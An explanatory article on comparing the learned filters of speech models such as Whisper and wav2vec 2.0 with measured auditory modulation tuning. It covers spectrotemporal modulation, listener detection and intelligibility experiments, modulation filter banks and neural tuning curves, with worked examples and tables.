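# Checking learned speech filters against measured auditory tuning

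## Modulation tuning and the idea of checking speech models against hearing

Speech models are neural networks that turn recorded speech into text, categories or a compact code for another program. Most contain filters whose values were learned from large amounts of audio rather than set by hand. Hearing researchers have measured which patterns of change in a sound people can detect, and which ones make neurons in the ear and brain respond. Comparing a model's filters with those measurements is one way to work out what the filters respond to. The comparison relies on the concepts of modulation and tuning. Modulation is the variation of a sound's energy over time and across frequency. Tuning is the tendency of a neuron or an artificial filter to respond more strongly to some modulations than to others.

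### What a spoken sentence contains

Elliott and Theunissen (2009), in *The Modulation Transfer Function for Speech Intelligibility*, illustrate speech with the sentence "The radio was playing too loudly". A microphone captures it as a waveform, the air pressure at each instant, and speech models commonly receive 16,000 of these values per second. A plot of the waveform shows little besides loud and quiet stretches. A spectrogram shows more, because it splits the recording into frequency bands and plots the power in each band over time, with time running left to right and frequency running upwards. Vowels appear as long patches with a lot of structure from bottom to top, while many consonants appear as short bursts with little.

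The envelope is the slow rise and fall of a sound's amplitude, either overall or within one frequency band. *Neural Oscillations Carry Speech Rhythm through to Comprehension* uses a common method to extract the envelope of its example sentence, setting all negative pressure values to zero and then smoothing the result to leave only the slow changes. *Acoustic-Emergent Phonology in the Amplitude Envelope of Child-Directed Speech* notes that the envelope around 500 Hz is typically very different from the one around 5,000 Hz, because speech energy is spread unevenly across frequencies. For example, a vowel has more energy in the lower band, while a hissed "s" has more in the upper one.

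Temporal modulation is how fast the envelope fluctuates, in cycles per second (Hz). Adults produce around five syllables a second, and each syllable usually brings one swell of energy, so the envelope of speech fluctuates at about 5 Hz. Published figures differ a little. *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* (Chandravadia and Imam, 2026) analysed recorded digits in English, Arabic and Bengali and found the most envelope power between 1 and 5 Hz, with no clear peak for city noises such as jackhammers and car horns. The review *Temporal Processing in Audition* gives a peak around 5 Hz for speech in nine languages and around 2 Hz for Western music. Speech addressed to children under two also peaks near 2 Hz, so the peak depends on the style of speaking. Small differences between languages deserve less weight, because *Newborns' Language Discrimination May Not Reflect Sensitivity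 to Speech Rhythm* compared five languages and found little difference in the position or height of the peak. Phonemes, the individual speech sounds, are faster than syllables and correspond to modulations of roughly 15 to 30 Hz.

Spectral modulation is how closely peaks of energy are spaced along the frequency axis. In the middle of a vowel, the spectrum has a few broad peaks, the formants, which come from resonances of the vocal tract and give the vowel its identity. In English vowels they lie more than 500 Hz apart, which makes 2 cycles per kilohertz or fewer. Many narrow peaks, the harmonics, are superimposed on the formants at multiples of the rate at which the vocal folds pulse. A man's voice at 150 Hz therefore has 1,000/150, or about 6.7, cycles per kilohertz, and a woman's at 220 Hz has about 4.5. Elliott and Theunissen found that this fine modulation was concentrated at 6 to 11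 cycles per kilohertz in male voices and 3 to 7 in female voices.

Many auditory papers use cycles per octave instead of cycles per kilohertz. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the conversion between the two units depends on frequency. For example, a pattern with 4 cycles per kilohertz has 2 cycles in the octave from 500 to 1,000 Hz and 8 in the octave from 2,000 to 4,000 Hz.

The two-dimensional Fourier transform separates a spectrogram into its temporal and spectral modulations. When Elliott and Theunissen applied it to 100 sentences, temporal modulations below 10 Hz accounted for about 85% of the power. Most of the power was in modulations that were either slow with fine spectral detail (vowels) or fast with little spectral detail (consonants).

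These coordinates separate kinds of sound quite well. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrotemporal Modulation*, fed them to a small classifier to distinguish two kinds each of speech, music and environmental sound. It scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the six classes. The same type of classifier scored 0.48 with an ordinary spectrogram as input, and 0.85 to 0.88 with the outputs of large networks pretrained on millions of clips.

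### Filters, tuning curves and receptive fields

A filter computes a weighted sum of its input. Suppose the input is the envelope of one frequency band, and the filter adds up the last 125 milliseconds and subtracts the 125 milliseconds before that. Its output is large when the sound has just swelled. A steady sound gives zero because the two halves cancel, and so does an envelope fluctuating at 8 Hz, because each half then holds exactly one full cycle. For rates in between, the size of the response as a fraction of its maximum works out as follows:

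| Modulation rate (Hz) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative response | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0 |

This is a tuning curve, which plots the strength of a response against one property of the stimulus. The best modulation rate is the rate at the peak, here 3 Hz, although the filter's length of 250 milliseconds might have suggested 4 Hz. The upper cutoff rate is the rate above which the curve falls below a stated criterion. For this filter, it is about 5.3 Hz if the criterion is half the maximum and 4.3 Hz if it is 80% of the maximum. Above 8 Hz the response rises again to a second, lower peak near 12 Hz, so the best rate doesn't fully describe even a filter this simple.

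Auditory papers call any such curve or surface a modulation transfer function (MTF), but what it measures varies from paper to paper, which causes some confusion. For a listener, it may be the smallest modulation depth they can detect, or how much each range of modulations matters for understanding speech. For a neuron, the two common versions are a synchrony tuning curve, which gives how strongly the neuron's activity rises and falls in step with the envelope at each rate, and a rate tuning curve, which gives its average activity at each rate. *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition* (Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa, 2019) computes both for the units of an artificial network. The two curves can differ, because a unit that follows a 4 Hz envelope faithfully and a 50 Hz one not at all may have the same average activity for both.

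The spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) extends the weighted sum to the whole spectrogram. It is the pattern over time and frequency that best predicts a neuron's or unit's response under a linear model:

$$r(t) = \sum_f \sum_\tau h(f,\tau)\, S(f, t-\tau)$$

Here $S$ is the spectrogram, $r$ is the predicted response, and $h$ is the STRF, which has one weight for each frequency band $f$ and each delay $\tau$ into the past. Energy raises the response where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. The Fourier transform of $h$ gives the modulations the neuron responds to. For one sharply tuned neuron in *Spectrotemporal Processing in Spectral Tuning Modules of Cat Primary Auditory Cortex*, the transform peaks near 10 Hz and 1 cycle per octave.

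An STRF is an approximation, and sometimes a rough one. The review *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex* notes that synthetic test sounds and natural sounds yield different STRFs. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* shows that some single neurons in a speech-responsive region have several tuning peaks, while others have broad tuning or tuning to harmonics. A messy STRF alone therefore does not show that a model unit is unlike an auditory neuron.

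### Where the learned filters are

A learned filter is a convolution kernel (a block of weights that the network slides along its input), or a unit treated as a filter, whose shape comes from training. Its position in the model determines what it can be tuned to.

Some models take the raw waveform as input. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers like this in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*. One has 150 first-layer filters, each 16 milliseconds long. A filter that short covers about a sixteenth of a cycle at the syllable rate of about 4 Hz, so it cannot be tuned to that rate. The filters pick out audio frequencies, as the inner ear does, so it makes sense to compare them with a model of the ear's frequency analysis, such as the gammatone filterbank. Tuning to slow modulations has to arise in later layers, which combine information over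 longer stretches.

Other models receive a spectrogram. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes one with 80 frequency bands and passes it through two convolutional layers before its main stack of processing blocks. A filter in these layers spans both time and frequency, so it can be tuned to both temporal and spectral modulation. *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks* (Riad, Karadayi and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer in which each filter covers nine frequency bands and 1.1 seconds, enough for four cycles of a 4 Hz envelope. An unconstrained filter of that size has 999 weights. Each filter in this layer is instead a small wave patch defined by four adjustable numbers, and its modulation rates can be calculated from those numbers with simple trigonometry.

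Units deep inside a network have no kernel over the sound that can be plotted. Koumura and colleagues measured their tuning as a physiologist would, by playing the network noise with a modulated envelope and recording every unit in every layer. Whisper's encoder produces about 50 frames per second, so its units can follow an envelope in step only up to about 25 Hz. Faster modulation can show up only as a change in average activity. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) cites evidence that early Whisper layers mainly carry the envelope and fine spectral detail, while deeper ones carry more phonetic and articulatory information, so modulation tuning will probably describe the early layers better.

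### Filters without labels

Training sets a filter's weights but does not label what the filter responds to. The order of the filters is also arbitrary, so Vieting and colleagues had to sort their first-layer filters by peak frequency before a plot of them made sense.

One response is to have another AI model write the labels. Several groups do this for features, meaning patterns of activity that they extract from a speech model, but checking the labels is the weak point. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026), Google's Gemini both writes and grades the labels. The paper acknowledges that this is not an independent test and adds human ratings for a subset. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored labels by how well they predict when a feature is active, on a scale where 0.5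 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Labels scored 0.90 to 0.94 for text features but only 0.65 to 0.72 for audio features. *AudioSAE* (2026) warns that a feature for the vowel "A" can be labelled as a conversation between several speakers, because the labelling model receives only recordings of many people making an isolated sound.

Auditory measurements avoid circularity because researchers took them from listeners and neurons, without reference to the speech model. They are also in physical units, so a second laboratory can check a result such as "best rate 4 Hz, 0.5 cycles per octave" with a test tone generator. However, they describe a narrow set of properties, which does not include laughter or accent.

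The independence can also be lost on the model's side. Engineers designed the standard spectrogram inputs with human hearing in mind, so a model that uses them reflects some properties of hearing before training starts. Vieting and colleagues tried to remove that influence by starting from random filters on the waveform. Training still produced band-pass filters much like the gammatone filterbank, with the same error rates on the test recordings as a version that started from gammatone filters. The similarity came from training on speech, not from the initial filters.

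### Three claims of rising strength

Published comparisons support conclusions of very different strength, and it helps to name them.

The descriptive claim is that auditory terms fit a filter's tuning. It requires a clear tuning curve, but no evidence about brains beyond what goes into choosing the axes. The claim can still fail for some filters. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023) found that several first-layer filters of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model from Meta, pass more than one separate frequency band, so a single centre frequency describes them badly.

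The resemblance claim is that the model's tuning, or its activity more broadly, is close to a named set of biological measurements. Riad and colleagues reported such a match with human auditory cortex, and Koumura and colleagues found that networks that recognised sounds better had tuning more like the auditory system's. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* reports correlations between the layers of speech models and neural activity from the auditory nerve to the cortex. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model is close enough when it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

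The mechanism claim is that the model works the way the auditory system does. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) come close to making this claim in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. They trained wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of speech, used its activity to predict brain scans of 412 people listening to audiobooks, and took earlier results of this kind as a sign that networks "converge to brain-like computations". They caution that major differences remain, including the enormous amounts of data most such networks need.

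Most of the difficulty is in inferring a shared mechanism from a resemblance. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) scored 47 image and video models against brain scans of ten people watching short clips. For most brain regions, several quite different models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The study then added a harder requirement, that a model matched to one region should also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to all the others. This separated the tied models, and even top-ranked models often failed it. The study concluded that a good score may be enough to make a model useful for predicting brain activity, but that claims about similar computation may need stronger evidence. The work is on vision, but the argument does not depend on that.

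Tuning curves have the same weakness. The filter in the worked example peaks at 3 Hz because it compares two stretches of the recent past. Chandravadia and Imam built a speech recogniser from damped oscillators, which the sound pushes like pendulums. Each has its own frequency, and the network did best when these frequencies lay between 1 and 5 Hz. An oscillator at 3 Hz could have nearly the same tuning curve as the filter. When the sound stops, the filter's output ends within 250 milliseconds, whereas a lightly damped oscillator keeps swinging. An experimenter who had only the two curves, measured with steady sounds, could not tell which mechanism produced which curve.

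## Measuring the modulations listeners detect and need

Experiments on listeners provide two kinds of measurement to compare with a model's filters. Detection experiments measure the faintest modulation a person can hear in a meaningless sound. Intelligibility experiments remove modulations from speech and count the words people still understand. People can detect amplitude fluctuations at several hundred Hz, but the modulations they most need to follow a sentence lie between 1 and 7 Hz. A model filter tuned to 60 Hz is therefore well within the range people can detect but well above the range they most need for speech.

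### A detection trial

The usual test sound is noise whose amplitude rises and falls as a sine wave:

$$s(t) = \left(1 + m \sin 2\pi f t\right) C(t)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the noise, called the carrier, $f$ is the modulation rate, and $m$ is the depth, from 0 (plain noise) to 1 (the amplitude drops to zero once per cycle). Papers usually give the depth in decibels, as $20 \log_{10} m$, so a depth of 0.1 is −20 dB and a depth of 0.5 is about −6 dB. At −20 dB the amplitude swings between 0.9 and 1.1 times its average, a difference in level of only about 1.7 dB. Listeners with lower thresholds are better at hearing modulation.

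Experimenters use a forced choice to test whether listeners can detect modulation. The listener hears two or three bursts of noise, only one of which is modulated, and has to pick that one. Someone who hears no difference will still be right half the time with two bursts and a third of the time with three. Experimenters do this because, if listeners only reported whether they heard modulation, a cautious person would appear to hear worse than a confident one.

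A computer changes the depth from trial to trial. One common rule makes the modulation shallower after two correct answers in a row and deeper after every wrong answer. The depth then settles where it is equally likely to decrease or increase. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, that happens when $p^2 = 0.5$, or $p = 0.707$, so the threshold is the depth at which the listener is right 70.7% of the time. Repeating the procedure at many modulation rates gives the detection threshold curve.

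A rule that requires four correct answers in a row converges on 84% correct, because $0.84^4$ is about 0.5. Trine and Grantham measured seven listeners with this kind of rule and with one that converges on 50%. In their preliminary data, the two curves ran parallel at low modulation rates and moved closer together at higher ones. The criterion can therefore affect the shape of the curve as well as its height, so a model's thresholds should use the same percentage as the human data.

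### How the carrier changes the curve

*Temporal modulation transfer functions based upon modulation thresholds* (Viemeister, 1979) used wideband noise as the carrier and found a low-pass curve up to about 800 Hz, with listeners less sensitive to faster modulation. Above that rate, a difference in power also affects the result. Modulation at depth $m$ raises the average power of the noise by a fraction $m^2/2$, which is 0.5% at a depth of 0.1 but 50% at full depth. Listeners detect fast modulation only when it is deep, so they could pick the modulated burst because it is louder, and a model that only sums energy could do the same. When Viemeister removed the power difference, the low-pass shape extended to about 2,000 Hz.

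Overall level affected thresholds only for very quiet sounds. Thresholds improved when the modulation lasted longer, especially at slow rates. When the noise started and stopped with the modulation, the slowest rates became harder to detect, giving the curve a high-pass section at the slow end. This matters for testing models because short test clips also start and stop with the modulation, and a half-second clip holds only one cycle at 2 Hz.

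Narrowband noise gives a differently shaped curve. Dau, in *Modeling auditory processing of amplitude modulation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Oldenburg, tested listeners with narrow bands of noise centred on 5,000 Hz. The curve was low-pass at modulation rates below half the carrier's bandwidth and high-pass at faster rates, where listeners improved as the rate rose. The changeover comes near 157 Hz for a band 314 Hz wide. For a 3 Hz band it comes at 1.5 Hz, so nearly the whole curve is high-pass.

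This happens because the envelope of a narrow band of noise fluctuates randomly at rates up to roughly the width of the band. A listener trying to hear a 2 Hz modulation in noise 3 Hz wide has to distinguish it from random fluctuations at similar rates. The same noise has almost no random fluctuations near 30 Hz to interfere with a 30 Hz modulation.

A pure tone avoids this problem because its envelope is steady. With tones between 2,000 and 9,000 Hz, Dau's listeners had equally good thresholds at every modulation rate from 10 Hz to about 100 Hz. Above that, thresholds worsened by 2 to 5 dB per doubling of the rate, then improved again at still higher rates. They improved because listeners began to use a different cue. Modulating a 5,000 Hz tone at 800 Hz, for example, adds tones at 4,200 and 5,800 Hz, which listeners begin to hear separately.

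A description of a human detection curve is incomplete unless it names the carrier. *Human-Like Modulation Sensitivity Emerging through Optimization to Natural Sound Recognition* (Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa, 2023) collected human curves from several laboratories to repeat the experiments on a network, and copied six combinations of carrier and duration.

### The modulation filter bank

Viemeister explained the wideband curve with a model that smooths the envelope with a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds, which corresponds to a cutoff of $1/(2\pi \times 0.0025)$, or about 64 Hz. The model fits wideband noise well but fits the other carriers less well. Such smoothing would weaken a 64 Hz modulation of a tone by 3 dB, yet thresholds for tones stay flat up to about 100 Hz. Dau makes this argument against a general low-pass filter at 50 to 60 Hz, which other researchers had often proposed.

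Dau's alternative is a modulation filter bank, a set of band-pass filters that each respond to a limited range of envelope rates, much as each channel in the inner ear responds to a limited range of audio frequencies. Filters centred at rates up to 10 Hz are 5 Hz wide. From 10 to 1,000 Hz, each filter is half as wide as its centre rate, so the one at 200 Hz is 100 Hz wide. A final stage combines the outputs in the statistically best way to decide which burst was modulated.

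This bank produces a low-pass threshold curve for wideband noise even though none of its band-pass filters favours slow modulation. Random fluctuations in wideband noise are spread about evenly over modulation rates, so a filter twice as wide lets through twice as much random power. An imposed modulation needs twice the power to be detected, an increase of 3 dB. The filter width doubles twice between 20 and 80 Hz, so the predicted threshold rises by 6 dB and the required modulation depth doubles.

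The same mechanism accounts for the narrowband curves, because a filter tuned above the carrier's bandwidth picks up little of its random wavering. Dau also tested the mechanism more directly by having listeners detect a test modulation on a 5,000 Hz tone that carried a competing modulation with rates from 90 to 210 Hz. The results again suggested separate channels for different rates, and the model came within a few dB of the listeners throughout. It did not reproduce the worsening of thresholds above 100 Hz for high-frequency tones, which Dau attributed to a loss of information later in the auditory system.

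A threshold curve reflects the combined effect of carrier, filters and decision, so it is not directly comparable to the tuning curve of any one filter. Viemeister's low-pass curve is consistent with a network that has separate filters for 2, 4, 8 and 16 Hz, and it gives no special support to a network with one low-pass filter. The filter widths in Dau's bank make a fairer comparison. For example, the 3 Hz filter from the previous section's worked example is about 3 Hz wide at 71% of its peak, somewhat narrower than the 5 Hz width in Dau's bank.

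### Spectral and temporal modulation together

To measure both kinds of modulation at once, researchers use ripples, which are broadband sounds with evenly spaced peaks that drift up or down in frequency. The envelope of a ripple is

$$s(t,x) = 1 + m \sin\left(2\pi \omega t + 2\pi \Omega x\right)$$

where $x$ is the position in octaves, $\omega$ is the temporal modulation in Hz and $\Omega$ is the spectral modulation in cycles per octave. The review *Beyond speech perception* uses a ripple with 4 Hz and 2 cycles per octave as an example. At any one audio frequency its energy swells four times a second, at any one instant it has two peaks per octave, and the pattern drifts at 4/2, or 2, octaves per second. Setting $\Omega$ to zero gives the ordinary amplitude modulation of the earlier experiments.

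Chi, Gao and colleagues (1999), in *Spectro-Temporal Modulation Transfer Functions and Speech Intelligibility*, measured thresholds for many such ripples. The resulting surface is low-pass in both temporal and spectral modulation, with 50% bandwidths of about 16 Hz and 2 cycles per octave. It reproduces Viemeister's temporal curve and an earlier purely spectral curve as special cases.

Veugen, van Opstal and van Wanrooij (2022), in *Reaction Time Sensitivity to Spectrotemporal Modulations of Sound*, studied the same surface using reaction times. Six listeners pressed a button as soon as steady noise turned into a ripple. The ripples covered 136 combinations of rate, direction and spacing, all at a depth of 0.5. With both ears, listeners responded fastest, in about 250 milliseconds, to ripples of around 8 Hz and 0.75 cycles per octave. Listeners could detect patterns up to 4 cycles per octave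 but did very poorly at 8 cycles per octave.

Veugen and colleagues describe their surface, and those of earlier threshold studies, as band-pass, whereas Chi and colleagues call theirs low-pass. They disagree mostly about slow modulation rates. Elliott and Theunissen point out that the thresholds of Chi and colleagues are slightly worse at the lowest rates. Reaction times exaggerate this decline because a 0.5 Hz ripple takes half a second to reach its first peak, and listeners cannot respond to a change that has barely begun. Thresholds are therefore a better reference than reaction times for judging a model's slow filters.

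The surface nearly separates into a temporal curve and a spectral curve. Veugen and colleagues found that the product of the two accounted for 87% of the variation when listeners used both ears, and that adding a second pair of curves raised this to 97%. Testing a model separately on temporal and spectral modulations therefore gives a decent first approximation to the human surface, but misses some of the slow temporal behaviour.

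### Removing modulations from speech

Detection thresholds leave open whether a listener uses a modulation when following a sentence. Elliott and Theunissen answered this by taking modulations out of recorded sentences, in the following steps:

1. They computed a spectrogram and took the logarithm of its amplitude. The pulsing of the vocal folds and the resonances of the vocal tract combine by multiplication, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum that the next step can separate.
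2. They applied the two-dimensional Fourier transform and kept both the amplitude and the phase of each modulation.
3. They set the amplitudes in one region to zero.
4. They reversed the transform to get a spectrogram without those modulations.
5. They searched for a waveform with that spectrogram, using an algorithm that improves its guess 20 times. The remaining mismatch averaged 2.5% for unfiltered control sentences and 6.3% for heavily filtered ones.

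For the experiments that removed everything above a cutoff, they used a shortcut that imposes smoothed envelopes directly on bands of noise.

The listeners were native speakers of American English with normal hearing, 20 in the first experiment and 17 in the second. Each heard 100 short sentences once, in white noise, and typed the words they heard. The speech was 7 dB or 2 dB more intense than the noise, or 3 dB less intense. At the middle level, listeners reported about 90% of the words in control sentences. The main results at that level were:

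| Modulations removed | Effect on words reported |
|---|---|
| All above 12 Hz | Significant loss |
| All above 6 Hz | Further significant loss |
| All above 4 cycles/kHz | Significant loss |
| 1–3 Hz, or 3–7 Hz | Largest losses from any temporal band |
| 7–15 Hz | Small but significant loss |
| Below 1 cycle/kHz | Significant loss |
| 1–3 cycles/kHz, or 3–7 cycles/kHz | No significant change |
| All above 7.75 Hz and all above 3.75 cycles/kHz | 75% of words still correct |

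The paper's abstract describes the first and third results as losses from removing modulations "below" 12 Hz and 4 cycles per kilohertz, but this wording is easy to misread. The filters removed everything above a cutoff, and these two values are the cutoffs at which scores began to drop significantly.

Elliott and Theunissen call the region kept in the last row the core. It contains the slow, coarse part of the spectrogram, and listeners can understand three words in four from it, even in noise. Its most important parts are the regions at 1–7 Hz and below 1 cycle per kilohertz.

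### Redundancy in the word scores

In the table, removing the band from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7 cycles per kilohertz did no measurable harm, but lowering the cutoff from 4 to 2 cycles per kilohertz did. Listeners can apparently recover some information about the formants from the finer spectral modulations, which remain when a band is removed from the middle but not when everything above a low cutoff is removed.

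Elliott and Theunissen checked this by removing bands from sentences that already contained only the core. In these reduced sentences, every spectral band they removed lowered the scores. Scores fell most without the band below 0.25 cycles per kilohertz, which is the broad balance of energy between regions of the spectrum several kilohertz apart. A band that looks unimportant in the full sentence may therefore be one that listeners use but can replace with information from other bands.

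The intelligibility MTF is a single surface made by multiplying the losses measured separately for temporal and spectral filtering. It is band-pass for temporal modulations and low-pass for spectral ones. Multiplying assumes that the two kinds of loss are independent, but the core experiment showed that different parts of the speech signal can substitute for each other. Every filter also removed a whole strip of modulations, so no listener heard a sentence with only one small patch missing. The surface's broad outline is well supported, but the evidence for any small patch is too indirect to judge a model on.

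The range of modulations listeners need also depends on the test. Elliott and Theunissen cite earlier experiments in which people understood speech in quiet from only four frequency bands, roughly equivalent to a cutoff of 1 cycle per kilohertz, but benefited from additional bands in noise. Silipo, Greenberg and Arai (1999), in *Temporal constraints on speech intelligibility as deduced from exceedingly sparse spectral representations*, reduced speech to a few narrow slits of the spectrum and found that modulations of 10 to 25 Hz were particularly important for information above 1,500 Hz. Listeners probably relied on these modulations, which are faster than the 1 to 7 Hz region, because sparse speech is less redundant and offers fewer substitutes for them. The intelligibility MTF also pools all audio frequencies, which would hide a need that is specific to high ones.

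### Choosing a reference for a model

Detection curves help show whether listeners could hear what a model discards. If a network compresses speech and its designers want listeners to notice no loss, discarding any modulation above the detection threshold could cause an audible error, even if that modulation does not help listeners recognize words. A fair test gives the model the same task as the listeners, with the same carrier, duration and percentage correct used to define threshold.

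The intelligibility MTF is useful for asking which modulations a speech recogniser needs. If most of a recogniser's early filters respond to modulations below 7 Hz and below 1 cycle per kilohertz, their tuning agrees with the human results. But the MTF measures how many words listeners miss, whereas a tuning curve measures response strength, and a model could respond strongly to modulations it doesn't use to recognise words. Playing the filtered sentences to the recogniser and counting its errors gives a measure that can be compared directly with the human one.

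Speech has most of its power at slow, coarse modulations, so a filter that only follows the power in its training data would partly match this reference. Elliott and Theunissen report that the band from 0.25 to 0.75 cycles per kilohertz has more power than the band below 0.25 but contributes less to understanding. A recogniser that, like people, loses more words without the lower band than without the higher one shows a similarity that power alone doesn't predict.

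Neither the detection curve nor the word-based MTF covers every use of speech. Removing modulations of 3 to 7 cycles per kilohertz leaves the words intelligible but makes many female voices sound male, so a voice-cloning model needs these modulations even though a transcription model does not.

The two references agree fairly well on upper limits, which are 16 Hz and 2 cycles per octave for detecting ripples and 12 Hz and 4 cycles per kilohertz for understanding sentences. The two spectral limits are the same around 500 Hz. Within those limits the references differ, because detection is nearly constant across spectral modulations while intelligibility depends most on the coarsest patterns. A filter tuned to 1.5 cycles per octave could therefore match the detection reference very well and the intelligibility reference poorly.

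### How much listeners differ

A published curve usually averages several people. Koumura and colleagues plotted each person's detection curve individually, then averaged the curves before comparing them with the network. Averaging removes noise, but it can also produce a curve that matches no individual listener. If one listener detects modulation best at 4 Hz and another at 16 Hz, the average curve is broader than either of theirs.

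Clinical tests give some idea of how much thresholds vary between listeners. *Auditory Tests for Characterizing Hearing Deficits in Listeners With Various Hearing Abilities* reports ripple thresholds for older people with normal hearing. For low-frequency carriers in the left ear, the mean was −7.7 dB with a standard deviation of 1.8 dB, so one standard deviation either side of the mean covers depths from about 0.34 to 0.51. In the right ear, the same group averaged −5.1 dB with a standard deviation of 3.1 dB. Listeners with hearing loss had worse thresholds, averaging −2.8 dB in the left ear and −1.6 dB in the right. A model threshold 2 dB from the human mean is therefore well within ordinary variation, but one 10 dB away is not.

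Some of the spread comes from the test. In *Portable automated rapid testing for auditory assessment*, older adults took a ripple test twice at home, and their two sets of results correlated at only 0.54. Their thresholds were also worse than published norms for young adults, so the choice of reference group can change the target.

Elliott and Theunissen report word scores with standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average. With 17 listeners, the standard deviation between people is about four times as large. Treating the published error bars as the human range would therefore exclude models that score as well as many of the listeners did. The study also covered only one language. Studies in Dutch and Japanese support the importance of modulations below 8 Hz, so the temporal result is a reasonable reference for a multilingual model, but the evidence for the spectral result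 is mainly from English.

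## Measuring modulation tuning in the auditory system

Researchers can use electrodes and brain scanners to examine one stage of hearing at a time. These measurements are closer to the tuning of a single model filter than a listener's threshold is. Neurons near the ear can follow modulations above 1,000 Hz, while neurons in primary auditory cortex, the first area of cortex to receive sound, mostly stop following them somewhere above 20 Hz. Even at the same stage, measurements differ with the test sound, the state of the animal and the rule for reading the tuning curve.

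### Two tuning curves from one neuron

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that a fine electrode can pick up. The experimenter first finds the neuron's best frequency, the pure-tone frequency to which it is most sensitive, then modulates a tone at that frequency (or a noise) at a series of rates, playing each rate many times. Both tuning curves come from the spike times recorded at each modulation rate. The rate tuning curve is the average number of spikes per second at each modulation rate.

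The synchrony tuning curve needs a measure of how consistently the spikes fall at the same point in the modulation cycle. Physiologists usually use vector strength. Imagine a clock whose hand goes round once per modulation cycle, and draw an arrow of length one in the direction of the hand at each spike. Vector strength is the length of the average arrow:

$$VS = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos 2\pi f t_k\right)^2 + \left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sin 2\pi f t_k\right)^2}$$

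Here $f$ is the modulation rate, $t_k$ is the time of spike $k$, and $n$ is the number of spikes. The value is 1 if every spike falls at the same point in the cycle and 0 if the spikes are spread evenly around it.

A 10 Hz modulation has a cycle of 100 milliseconds. If a neuron fires at 20, 120, 230 and 310 milliseconds, its spikes fall 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of the way through a cycle. The cosines of these phases add up to 1.12 and the sines to 3.44, so the vector strength is 0.90. If a second neuron fires at 20, 140, 270 and 390 milliseconds, its spikes fall 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 of the way through. The first and third are half a cycle apart, as are the second and fourth, so each pair cancels and the vector strength is 0. Both neurons fire four spikes in 400 milliseconds, so their average rates are identical.

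A neuron whose firing rate exactly follows the shape of the envelope has a vector strength of half the modulation depth, or 0.5 for a fully modulated sound. Higher values mean that the spikes cluster more tightly within each cycle than they would if they followed the envelope. A neuron that fires two equal bursts per cycle, half a cycle apart, has a vector strength of 0, however precise its timing.

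A neuron that fires only a few spikes can also have a high vector strength by chance. The Rayleigh test estimates the probability that randomly timed spikes would reach a given vector strength, which is roughly $e^{-n\,VS^2}$ for $n$ spikes. This probability is about 4% for the first neuron above, so its vector strength of 0.90 is weak evidence because it comes from only four spikes. With 100 spikes, the probability of reaching a vector strength of just 0.3 is about 0.01%.

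The next table shows both curves for an invented neuron. Suppose the experimenter played each modulation rate for 20 seconds in total.

| Modulation rate (Hz) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector strength | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Spikes per second | 12 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 12 |

The neuron's best modulation rate is 8 Hz on the synchrony curve and 32 Hz on the rate curve. Its upper cutoff rate depends on the criterion. The cutoff is about 23 Hz if it is defined as the rate where synchrony falls to 70% of its maximum, and 32 Hz if it is defined as the rate where synchrony falls to half. Some researchers instead use the fastest rate at which synchrony is still statistically significant. This gives a cutoff of 64 Hz, where the neuron fired 440 spikes and the Rayleigh probability is about 0.2%. A longer recording could raise this cutoff, because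 more spikes make weaker synchrony detectable. A model study that uses a measured cutoff should therefore use the same criterion.

### From the ear to the cortex

Each fibre of the auditory nerve carries a narrow range of audio frequencies, which limits how fast a modulation it can follow. Fast modulation of a tone adds new tones well above and below it in frequency, and a fibre that passes only the original tone receives a steady sound. Modulation coding in the nerve therefore weakens as the rate rises, but Zheng and Escabi (2008) cite evidence that neurons in the auditory nerve and brainstem can lock to the modulation cycle at rates above 1,000 Hz.

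At the next stage, the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem, some neurons begin to respond selectively to particular modulation rates. According to Encyclopedia.pub, multipolar cells there can have band-pass tuning to tones modulated at rates between 50 and 1,000 Hz.

In their review *Neural Processing of Amplitude-Modulated Sounds*, Joris, Schreiner and Rees (2004) describe two trends from brainstem to cortex. The highest modulation rate that affects a neuron falls, and tuning appears increasingly in the average firing rate. *Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* reports recordings from awake mice that place much of the second change between the cochlear nucleus and the inferior colliculus, a midbrain centre through which most auditory signals pass. Tuning to modulation rates between 4 and 160 Hz was poor in the cochlear nucleus, where neurons follow modulation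 at any rate up to several hundred Hz. It was far better in the inferior colliculus and only slightly better again in cortex.

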